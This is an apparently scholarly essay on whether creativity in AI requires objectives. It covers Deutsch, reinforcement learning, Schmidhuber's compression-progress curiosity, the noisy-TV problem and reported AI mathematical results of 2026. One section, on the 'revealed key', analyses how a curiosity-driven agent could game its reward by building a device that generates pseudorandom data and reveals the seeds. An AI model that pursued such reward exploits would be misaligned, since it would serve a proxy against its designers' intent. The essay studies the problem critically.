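IDyOT, by contrast, keeps running when it has no input. Ideas can develop out of the "noise of the resting brain" and reach awareness later. Toivonen expects IDyOT's goals to emerge from its current state and what it is attending to. He considers the ability to set one's own creative goals a major step towards greater creativity, and quotes the psychologists Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, who thought that greater and lesser creators differ in which problems they choose to solve.

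Prediction alone may not be able to produce goals. Barnden (2019), in *Time and consciousness*, quotes Wiggins as saying that goals "arise automatically through prediction" and objects that predictions are not goals. A listener may predict that the slow movement of a symphony will make them sad without wanting to be sad. Something has to make one predicted future more desirable than another, and Barnden thinks Wiggins needs to say what it is.

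IDyOT also has an objective in the broad sense. Wiggins and Sanjekdar say a single heuristic, information efficiency, drives it, and they call a lower average h "the measure of success, not the goal in itself". Nobody gives IDyOT a task from outside, but Wiggins has given it a permanent measure of its performance. If a working version developed its own goals, that would support Deutsch's picture of thinking but count against his view of how to build a thinker. Toivonen's commentary discusses what IDyOT "promises", and he proposes research into the goals that emerge in actual systems.

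### Learning that never finishes

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to loosen the link between learning and tasks. They criticise their own field's habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. For example, researchers who train a program to play Go or backgammon tend to assume that it will eventually play optimally and have nothing left to learn. This habit follows naturally from the field's standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, because every such process has at least one optimal way to act. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that never stop improving, and they call this learning as adaptation.

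Abel and colleagues propose a much smaller change than the one Deutsch wants. They quote the field's main textbook to point out that an agent can try to increase its reward forever without reaching a maximum. They doubt, on separate grounds, that a reward can express every goal, but they don't propose giving rewards up. They also leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no best solution to compare it with, and any answer to that question would be a new performance measure.

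Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticize Abel and colleagues for never defining adaptation, and look for a definition in evolution and novelty search. In their account, adaptation involves two processes. Selection for fitness improves organisms at what they already do, while a search for novelty produces new ways of living. Organisms avoid competition by moving into unoccupied niches, and they alter their surroundings, which creates further niches. They need only meet a minimal criterion, such as living long enough to reproduce, so there is no scale that ranks grass against grasshoppers. Hamidi and Deacon think that selection for fitness suits problems that can already be described, and that the search for novelty produces new objectives.

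Hamidi and Deacon's argument also requires evolution to work within one lifetime, though it normally takes many generations. Their precedent is the immune system, which recombines pieces of DNA semi-randomly and selects among the results, allowing it to recognise substances that neither the individual nor any ancestor has met. For the brain, they describe a simulation by Czégel and colleagues in which patterns of neural activity spread from one network to another according to how well they solve a problem. They also cite Bramley and colleagues, who see a person's growing understanding of the world as a Darwinian process in which concepts vary blindly and are selectively retained.

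This idea is close to Popper's guessing and criticising, though there is little evidence that brains work this way. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that few researchers have adopted older versions of it. They disagree with Deutsch about objectives, since they want to keep a fitness objective alongside the search for novelty.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Deutsch's premises are about how a mind judges ideas, but his conclusion is about how engineers can build a mind. He doesn't supply the step needed to connect them.

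Suppose that Popper is right and no formula can recognise a true theory. A training objective doesn't have to recognise one. It only has to favour programs that are better at finding good theories, and it can do that imperfectly. Nobody can say what the next great novel will be like, but teachers can still set exercises that make people better writers. (Deutsch would not like the comparison, since he thinks that testing can be counterproductive in human education too.)

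Mercury's orbit is a more exact example. By 1900 astronomers had known for decades that it didn't quite fit Newton's theory. General relativity would have scored higher than Newton's theory for predicting the orbit accurately, even if the score contained no notion of curved spacetime. An arbitrary formula fitted to Mercury alone would also have scored well, so a high score wouldn't have shown that a theory was true. But the score could still have guided a search. How far imperfect scores can take a learner has to be found by experiment, not inferred from the lack of a final criterion.

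A common reply to Deutsch is that guessing and testing can itself be programmed. An evolutionary algorithm already does this crudely, with mutations as the guesses and selection as the criticism. Deutsch accepts that creativity can be programmed. He holds that all thinking is computation and that an AGI would be a program, possibly a deterministic one. Such a program could revise its own standards of criticism. Some of its code would have to stay fixed, but that code need not be its objective, just as the fixed laws of physics that govern a brain are not the brain's objective. The reply does not settle whether training towards a testable objective could produce such a program.

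Deutsch thinks the human brain evolved because it helped people preserve their culture by copying their elders. Innovation was too rare to benefit anyone in a typical generation, so it exerted little or no evolutionary pressure. But copying complicated behaviour meant guessing at its purpose, and the same ability later produced science. If this is right, selection for imitation produced minds that can choose their own goals, so what a process selects for need not limit what it produces. However, natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no objective, and a language model that learns to imitate text may not develop the same way. Deutsch considers repeating the process with ape-like programs in a virtual world, and his main objection is the suffering it would cause.

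### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which put Deutsch's view to a harder test. Developers train language models on stated objectives, first to predict text and then to earn rewards for good answers. If such training could not lead to new knowledge, we would not expect these results.

One of them is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the rule maps into itself. When a globe turns, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, roughly a space with infinitely many directions and ordinary notions of length and angle, has a closed invariant subspace other than the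 zero point and the whole space. (The problem concerns complex spaces that are separable, meaning that a countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.)

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no non-trivial invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the history of the problem. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found such operators on Banach spaces, a more general class than Hilbert spaces. For Hilbert spaces, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that no such operator exists, but withdrew the claim after a gap was found. Enflo announced the same answer again in 2023. Claude was therefore not repeating an accepted result.

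Claude's route to the proof looks a good deal like conjecture and criticism. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a more modest problem. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of its operator separate. Claude instead joined copies of the same block with small perturbations, and it had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with the model on the presentation. Deutsch could fairly say that this supports his account of how knowledge grows. But it also suggests that a system can learn to guess and criticise by training towards objectives that people wrote down.

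A defender of Deutsch might answer that mathematics is a special case because it has a test that people can state in advance. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran Claude's formal proof through three independent checkers, and all three accepted it. The auditors also expanded the definitions to confirm that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. When they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should, since the altered statement is false. A checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but people had to make sure it was checking the right statement.

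The difference between proof and explanation matters more for Deutsch, who is interested in explanatory knowledge. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. The first machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, illustrates this difference. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge developed it with Claude over about six weeks and released some 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper. Anyone could therefore know that the hypothesis was true before many people could understand why. The objection is weaker for the invariant subspace result, which is short enough to read and which the mathematician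 Cătălin Badea has already explained step by step.

Deutsch can't easily treat mathematics as an exception, either. In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files III*, he says that mathematics differs from other fields in its subject matter, necessary truth, but that people create knowledge of it in the same way. If mathematical discovery takes the same kind of thinking as physics, trained systems have done at least some of that thinking.

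A case from physics is less settled. In November, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity in which a bounded region of spacetime has only finitely many independent states. VentureBeat reports that Chandrasekaran worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens. Six days later, Mogni (2026) argued in a comment that Chandrasekaran had not established that any states satisfy the bound he imposes, or that there are finitely many of them. No proof checker can determine whether a theory describes the real world. Deutsch's second premise would lead one to expect this, although physicists also argue over theories that people produce without AI.

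### Choosing what to work on

Quantum gravity had already served as a test case in Deutsch's conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, Altman added that the result would still look like ordinary language model output. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

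Deutsch thinks the story behind a solution matters as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically translating motivations into actions or prompts into output. He thinks we know from people's histories that they are general intelligences, and that nobody can test for this the way they would test software.

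By this standard, the results of 2026 fall short. VentureBeat observes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a conjecture in algebraic complexity that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Both companies were probably working from mathematicians' existing list of important problems, since they would otherwise be unlikely to prove the same conjecture at the same time. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes AI systems as resolving major open questions autonomously, but a system can work autonomously on a question that somebody else chose. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to ask what they want for their subject as well as what will happen to it.

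Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each AI achievement and name another that would impress them. That complaint is mostly unfair to Deutsch, who wrote in 2019 that an AGI must choose its own objectives and be able to refuse a game of chess. But he also wrote that all the effort that ever made AI more capable had gone into narrowing its range of potential thoughts. That claim is hard to defend for GPT-6 Astra, which has also led the detailed proof work on a problem in particle physics.

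A model's story about why it chose its work is weak evidence by itself that it chose anything. Language models learn from countless such stories by people, so a model could produce a convincing one either way. Better evidence would be a model that took up a problem nobody had given it, turned down others, and had reasons that held up when people criticised them.

Deutsch's answer to Altman also seems to conflict with his earlier conclusion. The GPT models are trained on testable objectives, the technique he said engineers would have to drop. He may have accepted Altman's example only as a hypothetical he never expects to see. But if GPT-8 could in principle pass, then training on an objective that somebody else chose could produce a mind that chooses its own motivations.

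## The case for making creativity itself the reward

Deutsch thinks nobody can state in advance what a creative mind will aim for, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks a short formula is enough. Since 1990, he has argued that a machine will explore, run experiments and eventually produce science and art if it earns a reward for getting better at understanding what it observes. Critics doubt that this formula captures what people value in science and art.

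### How compression progress works

Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats explanations as compressed descriptions. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is short, and a thousand falling apples can be recorded by writing down the law and the small differences between its predictions and the actual falls. General relativity shortens the record further because it explains many of the remaining differences.

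*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) lists the four parts of a learner built on this idea:

1. A model predicts or compresses everything the learner has observed and done so far.
2. A learning algorithm keeps improving the model.
3. A formula turns each improvement into an intrinsic reward.
4. A separate reinforcement learner chooses the actions that it expects to earn the most reward.

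The reinforcement learner lets the system pick its own data, much as a scientist picks experiments. Schmidhuber imagines a world with red boxes, each containing a new but easily learned geometric pattern, and blue boxes containing random noise. Only opening red boxes improves the model, so the system learns to open the next red box even though it has never seen the pattern inside.

In its simplest version, the reward is

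r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the whole history of observations, p_old is the model before a round of learning and p_new is the model after it. C(p, h) is the cost in bits of recording the history with the help of a model p. It includes the bits for writing down the model itself and the bits for correcting the model's mistakes.

Counting the length of the model stops the learner from earning reward by memorising. A model that stored a copy of the history would make no mistakes, but it would be as long as the history, so it would save no space. The formula also applies both models to the same history, including the newest observations. If 500 bits of noise arrive, any model needs about 500 more bits to record them. A learner that compared yesterday's total with today's would count the noise as a loss, but when both models record today's history, the extra 500 bits cancel out.

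Suppose a robot's camera supplies 1,000 bits each time the robot visits a room. The table shows how many extra bits the robot needs to record one visit.

| What the robot sees | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A screen of white noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A tiled floor, first visit | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| The same floor, later visit | 5 | 5 | 0 |

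The 60 bits describe one tile and the rule for repeating it. On later visits the robot only has to note that it is looking at the same floor. The robot can't learn anything from the darkness, which is too predictable, or from the noise, which can't be predicted at all, so Schmidhuber calls both boring.

*Driven by Compression Progress* uses this difference to separate beauty from interest. The fewer bits an observer needs to describe something, the more beautiful it is to them, which is why mathematicians admire short proofs. It is interesting only while that number is falling. In Schmidhuber's terms, interestingness is the first derivative of beauty, or the steepness of the learning curve. The best song to choose is therefore unfamiliar enough to contain something new, but familiar enough that the listener can learn its pattern quickly. This rules out a song they have just heard ten times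 and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to them.

Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains physics, painting, music and jokes. In his view, a good work of art connects patterns that seemed unrelated, so that the observer can describe them together in fewer bits. This account explains why people tire of a song. It is harder to test as a general theory of art, because Schmidhuber sets aside pleasure from other sources, such as a song's association with a first kiss. If people love music that offers little compression progress, a defender can always attribute their love to one of these other sources.

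Unlike the advocates of novelty search, Schmidhuber does not claim to do without objectives. *Driven by Compression Progress* says that its framework "essentially specifies the objectives of a curious or creative system" and leaves open how to achieve them. It also says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and that curiosity helps them because a better explanation of the past usually helps to predict the future. Schmidhuber would build curiosity in from the start because a machine with limited computing time might take too long to discover its value. He acknowledges that this ignores cases where curiosity does harm.

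### Other measures of interestingness

Several alternatives to compression progress are easier to compute, so researchers have used them more often. Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber review them in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026).

The simplest measure is rarity. A program can count its visits to each situation and receive a reward of, for example, 1/√n for the nth visit, so that the reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. In a small world, this reward eventually leads the program to visit everything equally often, after which it has nothing more to gain. In a large world, situations rarely repeat exactly, so somebody has to decide which ones are similar enough to count as the same. Lehman and Stanley faced the same choice when they decided how to describe where a robot had been in a maze.

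In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded a learner for prediction error, so it earned reward when its model was wrong. This draws the learner to noise, because its predictions of noise are always wrong. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs. If a learner thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and an experiment moves it to 90% and 10%, the gain is

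0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A learner that already knows a screen shows pure noise gains no information from watching it, so rewarding information gain avoids the trouble with prediction error. But the learner has to keep track of a probability for every hypothesis, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) says the usual ways of doing this take a lot of computation and are hard to scale up to images. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that information gain usually ignores the length of the model.

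Learning progress is more general than compression progress. It rewards improvement on an objective the designer chooses, such as prediction or a skill like grasping. Its usefulness as a guide therefore depends on that objective, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that many objectives are too narrow to support open-ended learning. Someone who uses learning progress to avoid choosing a task still has to choose one. Compression progress always measures improvement in bits, so Schmidhuber's case for it depends on whether that one measure is good enough for everything a creative system might do.

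### The noisy TV

A thought experiment made the problem with rewarding prediction error well known. A robot rewarded for surprise comes across a television showing static. Each frame surprises it, so it watches forever. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) built this television in a simulation for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

They had started by testing what an agent could learn from surprise alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never saw the score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it would have revealed part of the task in games where an agent can do well just by trying to stay alive. One kind of agent still scored more points than one that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played each other at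 *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game's software broke down.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that a learner can do without a task, because the task may have been built into the design of the games' levels. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues suggest that designers make new sights coincide with rising scores to keep human players interested. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curiosity had little to do with the score or the agent explored badly, and there the curious agent could do worse than a random one.

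The television test used a maze of nine rooms. An agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for surprise, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

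A better model would not have solved this problem, because even a perfect model can't predict which channel will come next, so the agent's average surprise stays high. One of the two kinds of agent in the experiment measured surprise only in features that helped it work out which action it had taken. This method filters out things the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, but it gives little protection against a television when the agent can change the channel.

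### Later remedies

A few months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a way around the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They distinguished four reasons why a prediction can fail, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: the learner may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or the training may have gone badly.

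Burda and colleagues gave the learner a prediction problem whose answer is never random. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The same picture always produces the same list, so the second network's error is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a picture is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards and many traps, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run without any reward from the game found 21 rooms. Burda and colleagues knew that rewarding improvement in prediction was another way to avoid the problem of noise, but thought it took too much computation to use on a large scale.

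Recent work has returned to rewarding a model's improvement. In Hou and colleagues' method, a second network estimates how wrong the previous version of the model would have been, and the reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. They tested seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counting how many the car reached. Then they added an action that replaced the car's readings with random numbers. The agent that relied on features of its own actions fell from 91% of the regions to 13%, while the new method fell from 77% to 67%, the smallest loss of the seven. But several other methods explored more without noise, and the new method's lead over the runner-up with noise (67% against 61%) was small compared with the variation between runs.

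*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared the main measures in a grid world of 900 squares. In one half of the grid, each square always displayed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while in the other half, each square displayed a new random picture at every visit. Agents with different rewards explored the grid for 35,000 steps, and the researchers then measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed pictures. The table gives the average error over five runs.

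| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Rarity of the square | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the predicted noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed "half black" for every pixel would get an error of 7.07, so the agents that sought surprise had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The random network failed when its input was the pictures because static almost never repeats a frame, so each new frame is unfamiliar. Rewarding improvement, which is meant to help exploration, did worse than moving at random. This is the more awkward result for Schmidhuber, although random movement is hard to beat here because the grid has no obstacles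 and a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable half.

Bhaskara and Wang blame the way the improvement was measured. The agent made one observation, adjusted its model and checked how much the error on that observation had dropped. This estimate was very noisy and did not measure the model's errors on everything else the agent had seen. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new models on the entire history, but doing this at every step takes computation that grows with the square of the number of steps.

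They found a shortcut. If the error on some observation goes from 5 to 4 to 2 to 1 over the course of training, the improvements are 1, 2 and 1. Their sum is 4, which is just the first error minus the last. The same cancellation works for every observation in the history, so the agent doesn't have to recheck old observations. It needs only the current error and an estimate of what the error will be when training is over:

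reward = current error − predicted final error

A second network, the critic, learns to make this estimate. Its task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard a square is to predict, not what the picture will be. On the noisy squares, its estimates came within 5% of the true value after about 400 steps. The method had the lowest error of any that wasn't given the noise level beforehand. Bhaskara and Wang have tested it only on this grid, so nobody knows yet how well it would work on video or in the physical world.

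The noisy TV is therefore a serious objection to rewarding surprise, but not to rewarding compression progress, because an agent can't make progress in compressing static. Schmidhuber's theory was harder to implement than its rivals, but engineers now have approximations to it that need less computation. Data that looks like static but isn't poses a worse problem.

### The revealed key

In 2009, Steve Rayhawk described a way to earn enormous amounts of compression progress without learning anything that people would care about. Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, analysed the idea in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010).

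A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small number called a seed into a long sequence of bits. The sequence looks like coin flips, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose a 20-bit seed is used to generate 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, bits. An agent that doesn't know the seed finds no pattern and has to store the sequence bit by bit. If somebody then reveals the seed, the agent can replace the whole sequence with the seed and the generator program. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the reward is 1,048,576 − 1,020, or 1,047,556 bits, compared with the 940 that the robot in the earlier example earned for understanding the tiled floor.

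The agent could then repeat this with a new seed. Knowing one seed doesn't help it guess the next, so the rewards need never run out. A powerful agent that cared only about compression progress would get more reward by building a machine that produces such sequences and reveals their seeds than by studying physics or composing music.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the same objection to Schmidhuber in person at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber had given a talk presenting gains in compression as a good goal for an AI, one that would lead to activities such as science and art. Yudkowsky replied during questions that the AI could get more reward from a device that encrypts strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the cryptographic key. Science does help an agent compress its observations, but, as with the arm that flipped the Lego block,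 a method the designer never had in mind can bring more reward.

The remedies for the noisy TV don't help here, because they detect data that the learner can never predict, and this data becomes perfectly predictable as soon as the agent has the key. The saving in bits is real, and the formula measures exactly what Schmidhuber designed it to measure.

#### When the flaw disappears

Looks shows that the size of the problem depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores time and counts only the length of a description, it can compress the sequence before anyone reveals the seed. It stores the first 20 or so bits, along with a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits and then generates the rest. This description is about as short as one containing the seed, so learning the seed barely shortens the description and the agent has no reason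 to build the machine.

The result is similar if running time counts slightly against a program. In one version of Schmidhuber's theory, halving a program's running time counts as much as shortening it by one bit, so a program that takes T steps has log₂ T bits added to its length. Generating the sequence takes about 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20 bits. To find the seed, the agent has to compare up to 2²⁰ seeds with the stored bits, which takes about 20 × 2²⁰ steps and adds about 24.3 bits. Learning the seed therefore saves only 4.3 bits.

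Both calculations assume that the agent can find and run the search program. A modern computer could easily test a million seeds, so an agent looking for large rewards would use longer ones. No computer could finish the search for a 256-bit seed, a common length for cryptographic keys. Schmidhuber says that in practice the model will have a fixed number of computing steps per second to make its predictions. An agent with that limit has to store the full sequence until it gets the seed, and then it earns the full reward.

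The objection is serious because, as Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing time. An agent with unlimited time would escape the problem, but it would have little use for curiosity because it could find every pattern in its data by brute force.

A defender could reply that a real agent would probably never discover the trick. It starts out knowing nothing, and simple regularities in its surroundings would reward it long before it could build a cryptographic device. This is plausible for the small agents researchers have tested, but less reassuring for more capable agents, which would be better at finding unusual sources of reward. Schmidhuber hopes the drive will eventually produce artificial scientists, which would be capable agents of this kind. His theory also allows a designer to combine compression progress with external rewards. But somebody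 would have to specify those rewards, and they would have to be strong enough to outweigh a million bits whenever the agent gets a new seed.

#### Looks's repair

Looks proposes weighted compression progress, which weights progress by the importance of the data. Progress on books or pictures of human faces would count, but progress on a pseudorandom sequence would not. He describes this version as less elegant but perhaps more practical, and he thinks it describes people better. We take a special interest in faces and relationships, and Looks holds that even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience, which makes such data worth compressing.

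The repair deals with Rayhawk's example, but it gives up much of the theory's appeal, which was that Schmidhuber's formula could be applied to any data without anyone deciding what was worth knowing. With weights, somebody has to decide, and the weights will reflect what that person values. The weights could also have their own loopholes. For instance, an agent rewarded more for compressing books might encrypt a library and then decrypt it. To determine whether this should be rewarded, the designer would have to settle in advance whether the weight applies to the encrypted text or to the books.

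Looks's second reservation is about Schmidhuber's account of human taste. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards by a constant factor for each day of waiting. Experiments suggest instead that people value a reward r that is t days away at roughly r/(1 + t). Offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow, such a person values the 15 at only 7.5 and takes the 10. If both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth 0.91 and 1.25, and the same person prefers to wait for the 15. People who discount this way won't reliably look at a painting in the order that would teach them most, because they go for the quick rewards first. Looks suggests that the art people enjoy most is made so that they can't use up its surprises too soon. If that is right, a machine designed to share human taste would have to account for human impatience as well as compression.

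### Predicting where progress will come from

Another limitation of compression progress, which its rivals share, is that it measures how much a learner has gained from studying something only after the learner has done the work. A system that generates its own problems can't try them all, so it has to choose between them beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as a prediction. *Position*, a set of their conference slides, describes it as expected future compression progress "under further engagement".

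Their theory is about the shortest program that produces a piece of data. If a learner may use only programs that run quickly, the shortest one it can find may be long. Shorter programs become available as the limit on running time is raised. A graph of the shortest program's length against running time looks like a descending staircase, with flat stretches where extra time yields nothing shorter and drops where the learner discovers a shorter program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether someone who has seen the first part of the staircase can predict whether more drops will follow.

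Their answer is that the best clue to whether another drop will come is how recent the last one was. They measure the time since then in bits of complexity, roughly how much more complicated the learner has let its explanations become without finding a better one. If this stagnation length is s, the chance of another drop is about 2⁻ˢ, which is 1/8 after 3 bits and 1/1,024 after 10. The full result includes a correction that depends on the length of the data, so these figures show how quickly the chance shrinks and are not actual odds. The size and number of earlier drops make little difference, whereas many existing systems choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

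No prediction is possible without some assumption about what kinds of data the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, which they explain with a monkey at a keyboard:

- Under the length prior, the monkey types the data directly, so short strings are more likely than long ones.
- Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and the program produces the data, so data with a simple explanation is more likely.
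- Under the speed prior, the monkey must also type a limit on how long the program may run, so data that takes a long time to compute is unlikely.

The chance of progress falls exponentially under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, but it is much higher under the algorithmic prior. Let g be the gap between the length of the shortest description so far and the level of complexity the learner has already explored. Another drop in description length is about g − 1 times more likely under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, and the expected progress is about g(g − 1)/4 times greater. For a gap of 41 bits, these ratios are 40 and 410. Under the speed prior, there is almost no chance of further progress, because a learner in such a world would already have found any good explanation.

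The theorems have a practical weakness. To make them independent of any particular computer, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure running time with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

They therefore checked the predictions on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each:

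| System | How it works | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rules repeatedly rewrite a string of letters | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours | About 34 million |
| BF | A very small programming language | About 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs with different lengths and running times, so the researchers could draw the staircase for each of these outputs. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. The main departure from the theory was that the speed prior was less pessimistic than predicted, especially for Rule 110, where hardly any program finishes quickly.

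The agreement between such different systems is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on impossible running times. It is weaker evidence about science or art, because the data came from tiny programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a different pattern in subjects such as weather and living organisms, where each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles. A long record of discoveries might be a better sign there than a recent one. The same may be true of mathematics, where a rule that favours recent progress would have given someone little reason to start on the invariant subspace problem after decades without a solution.

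Herrmann and Schmidhuber want systems to judge for themselves what is worth studying, and doubt that a language model trained on human opinions could make that judgment for them. But their measure predicts how much progress a learner will make, not whether the progress will matter to anyone. They say a new object is most interesting when it reveals structure in what the learner already knows, or when existing knowledge makes the object much easier to describe. A 20-bit seed that explains a million bits of a pseudorandom sequence the learner had already stored fits this description. A machine that revealed a new seed every minute would also never stagnate for long. A learner that followed their advice would have good reason to keep returning to the machine, unless someone had told the learner that such sequences don't count.

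## The argument that creativity is itself a task

To stop a curious machine from collecting encrypted static, somebody has to tell it that such data doesn't count, which already looks like part of a task. Critics of taskless learning think that every proposal of this kind ends the same way. In their view, creativity is a task like any other, though an unusually hard one to write down. Their argument goes like this:

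1. A program that learns has to change, and it has to favour some changes over others.
2. Whatever decides between the changes is a criterion.
3. A criterion separates better changes from worse ones, so it provides a measure of success.
4. A problem with a measure of success is a task, so a program that learns to be creative has a task.

The first step is hard to dispute, since a network whose weights drift at random doesn't learn anything. The third is weaker, because a criterion for keeping changes need not measure success at anything. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the novelty score decided which robots would breed, but success meant reaching the goal. Natural selection keeps the organisms that reproduce, although nobody set reproduction as a problem. The argument therefore establishes that a learner has an objective in the broad sense, a quantity that some procedure raises. To show that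 the learner also has a task, the critic has to add that somebody chose the quantity because they wanted something from it. Engineers have done so for every program in this dispute so far, but the idea of learning doesn't require it.

### Artists and their vague goals

*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (Hertzmann, 2022) defends a version of the argument based on how artists work. Stanley and Lehman's popular book uses Elvis Presley as an example of discovery without an objective, because his signature sound came from playing around in the studio. Hertzmann replies that Elvis and his band did have an objective, to record a good song, though it was far less specific than the objectives computer scientists usually write.

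Hertzmann's best example is the Beatles' "Get Back". In January 1969, the band had a few weeks to write, record and perform an album, and Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until the beginnings of a song emerged. The band tried various ways of refining it, and for a while considered making it a protest song about anti-immigration policies. If they had released that version, listeners would surely have assumed that the politics came first. Hertzmann had a similar experience when he set out to paint a realistic watercolour of the Radcliffe Camera, a building in Oxford. He got frustrated, added ink outlines, and ended up happy with a picture in a style he hadn't intended. He concludes that the goal of painting is to make a good picture, which he admits may seem vacuous.

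To use this idea in a program, Hertzmann proposes "underspecified problems", which have many valid solutions that differ in style, medium or apparent intent. One example is "make me a nice painting of a tree in any style". The program would need a model of human judgement to assess its unfinished work, and Hertzmann considers building one a grand challenge. It would also need a good way of exploring, because an artist's early choices, such as starting on a dark background, can completely change the result. So he agrees with Stanley and Lehman that artists don't plan their discoveries, but he disagrees about whether anything has to be specified, because his program can't run until somebody supplies the model of judgement.

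Deutsch could object that a painter may also stop wanting to make a good picture. Hertzmann's theory allows for this. He applies it only to making a particular painting, and accepts open-endedness as a description of why people choose to paint at all. He also quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Hertzmann's case depends on that exception, while Deutsch is more interested in how someone comes to have such a goal.

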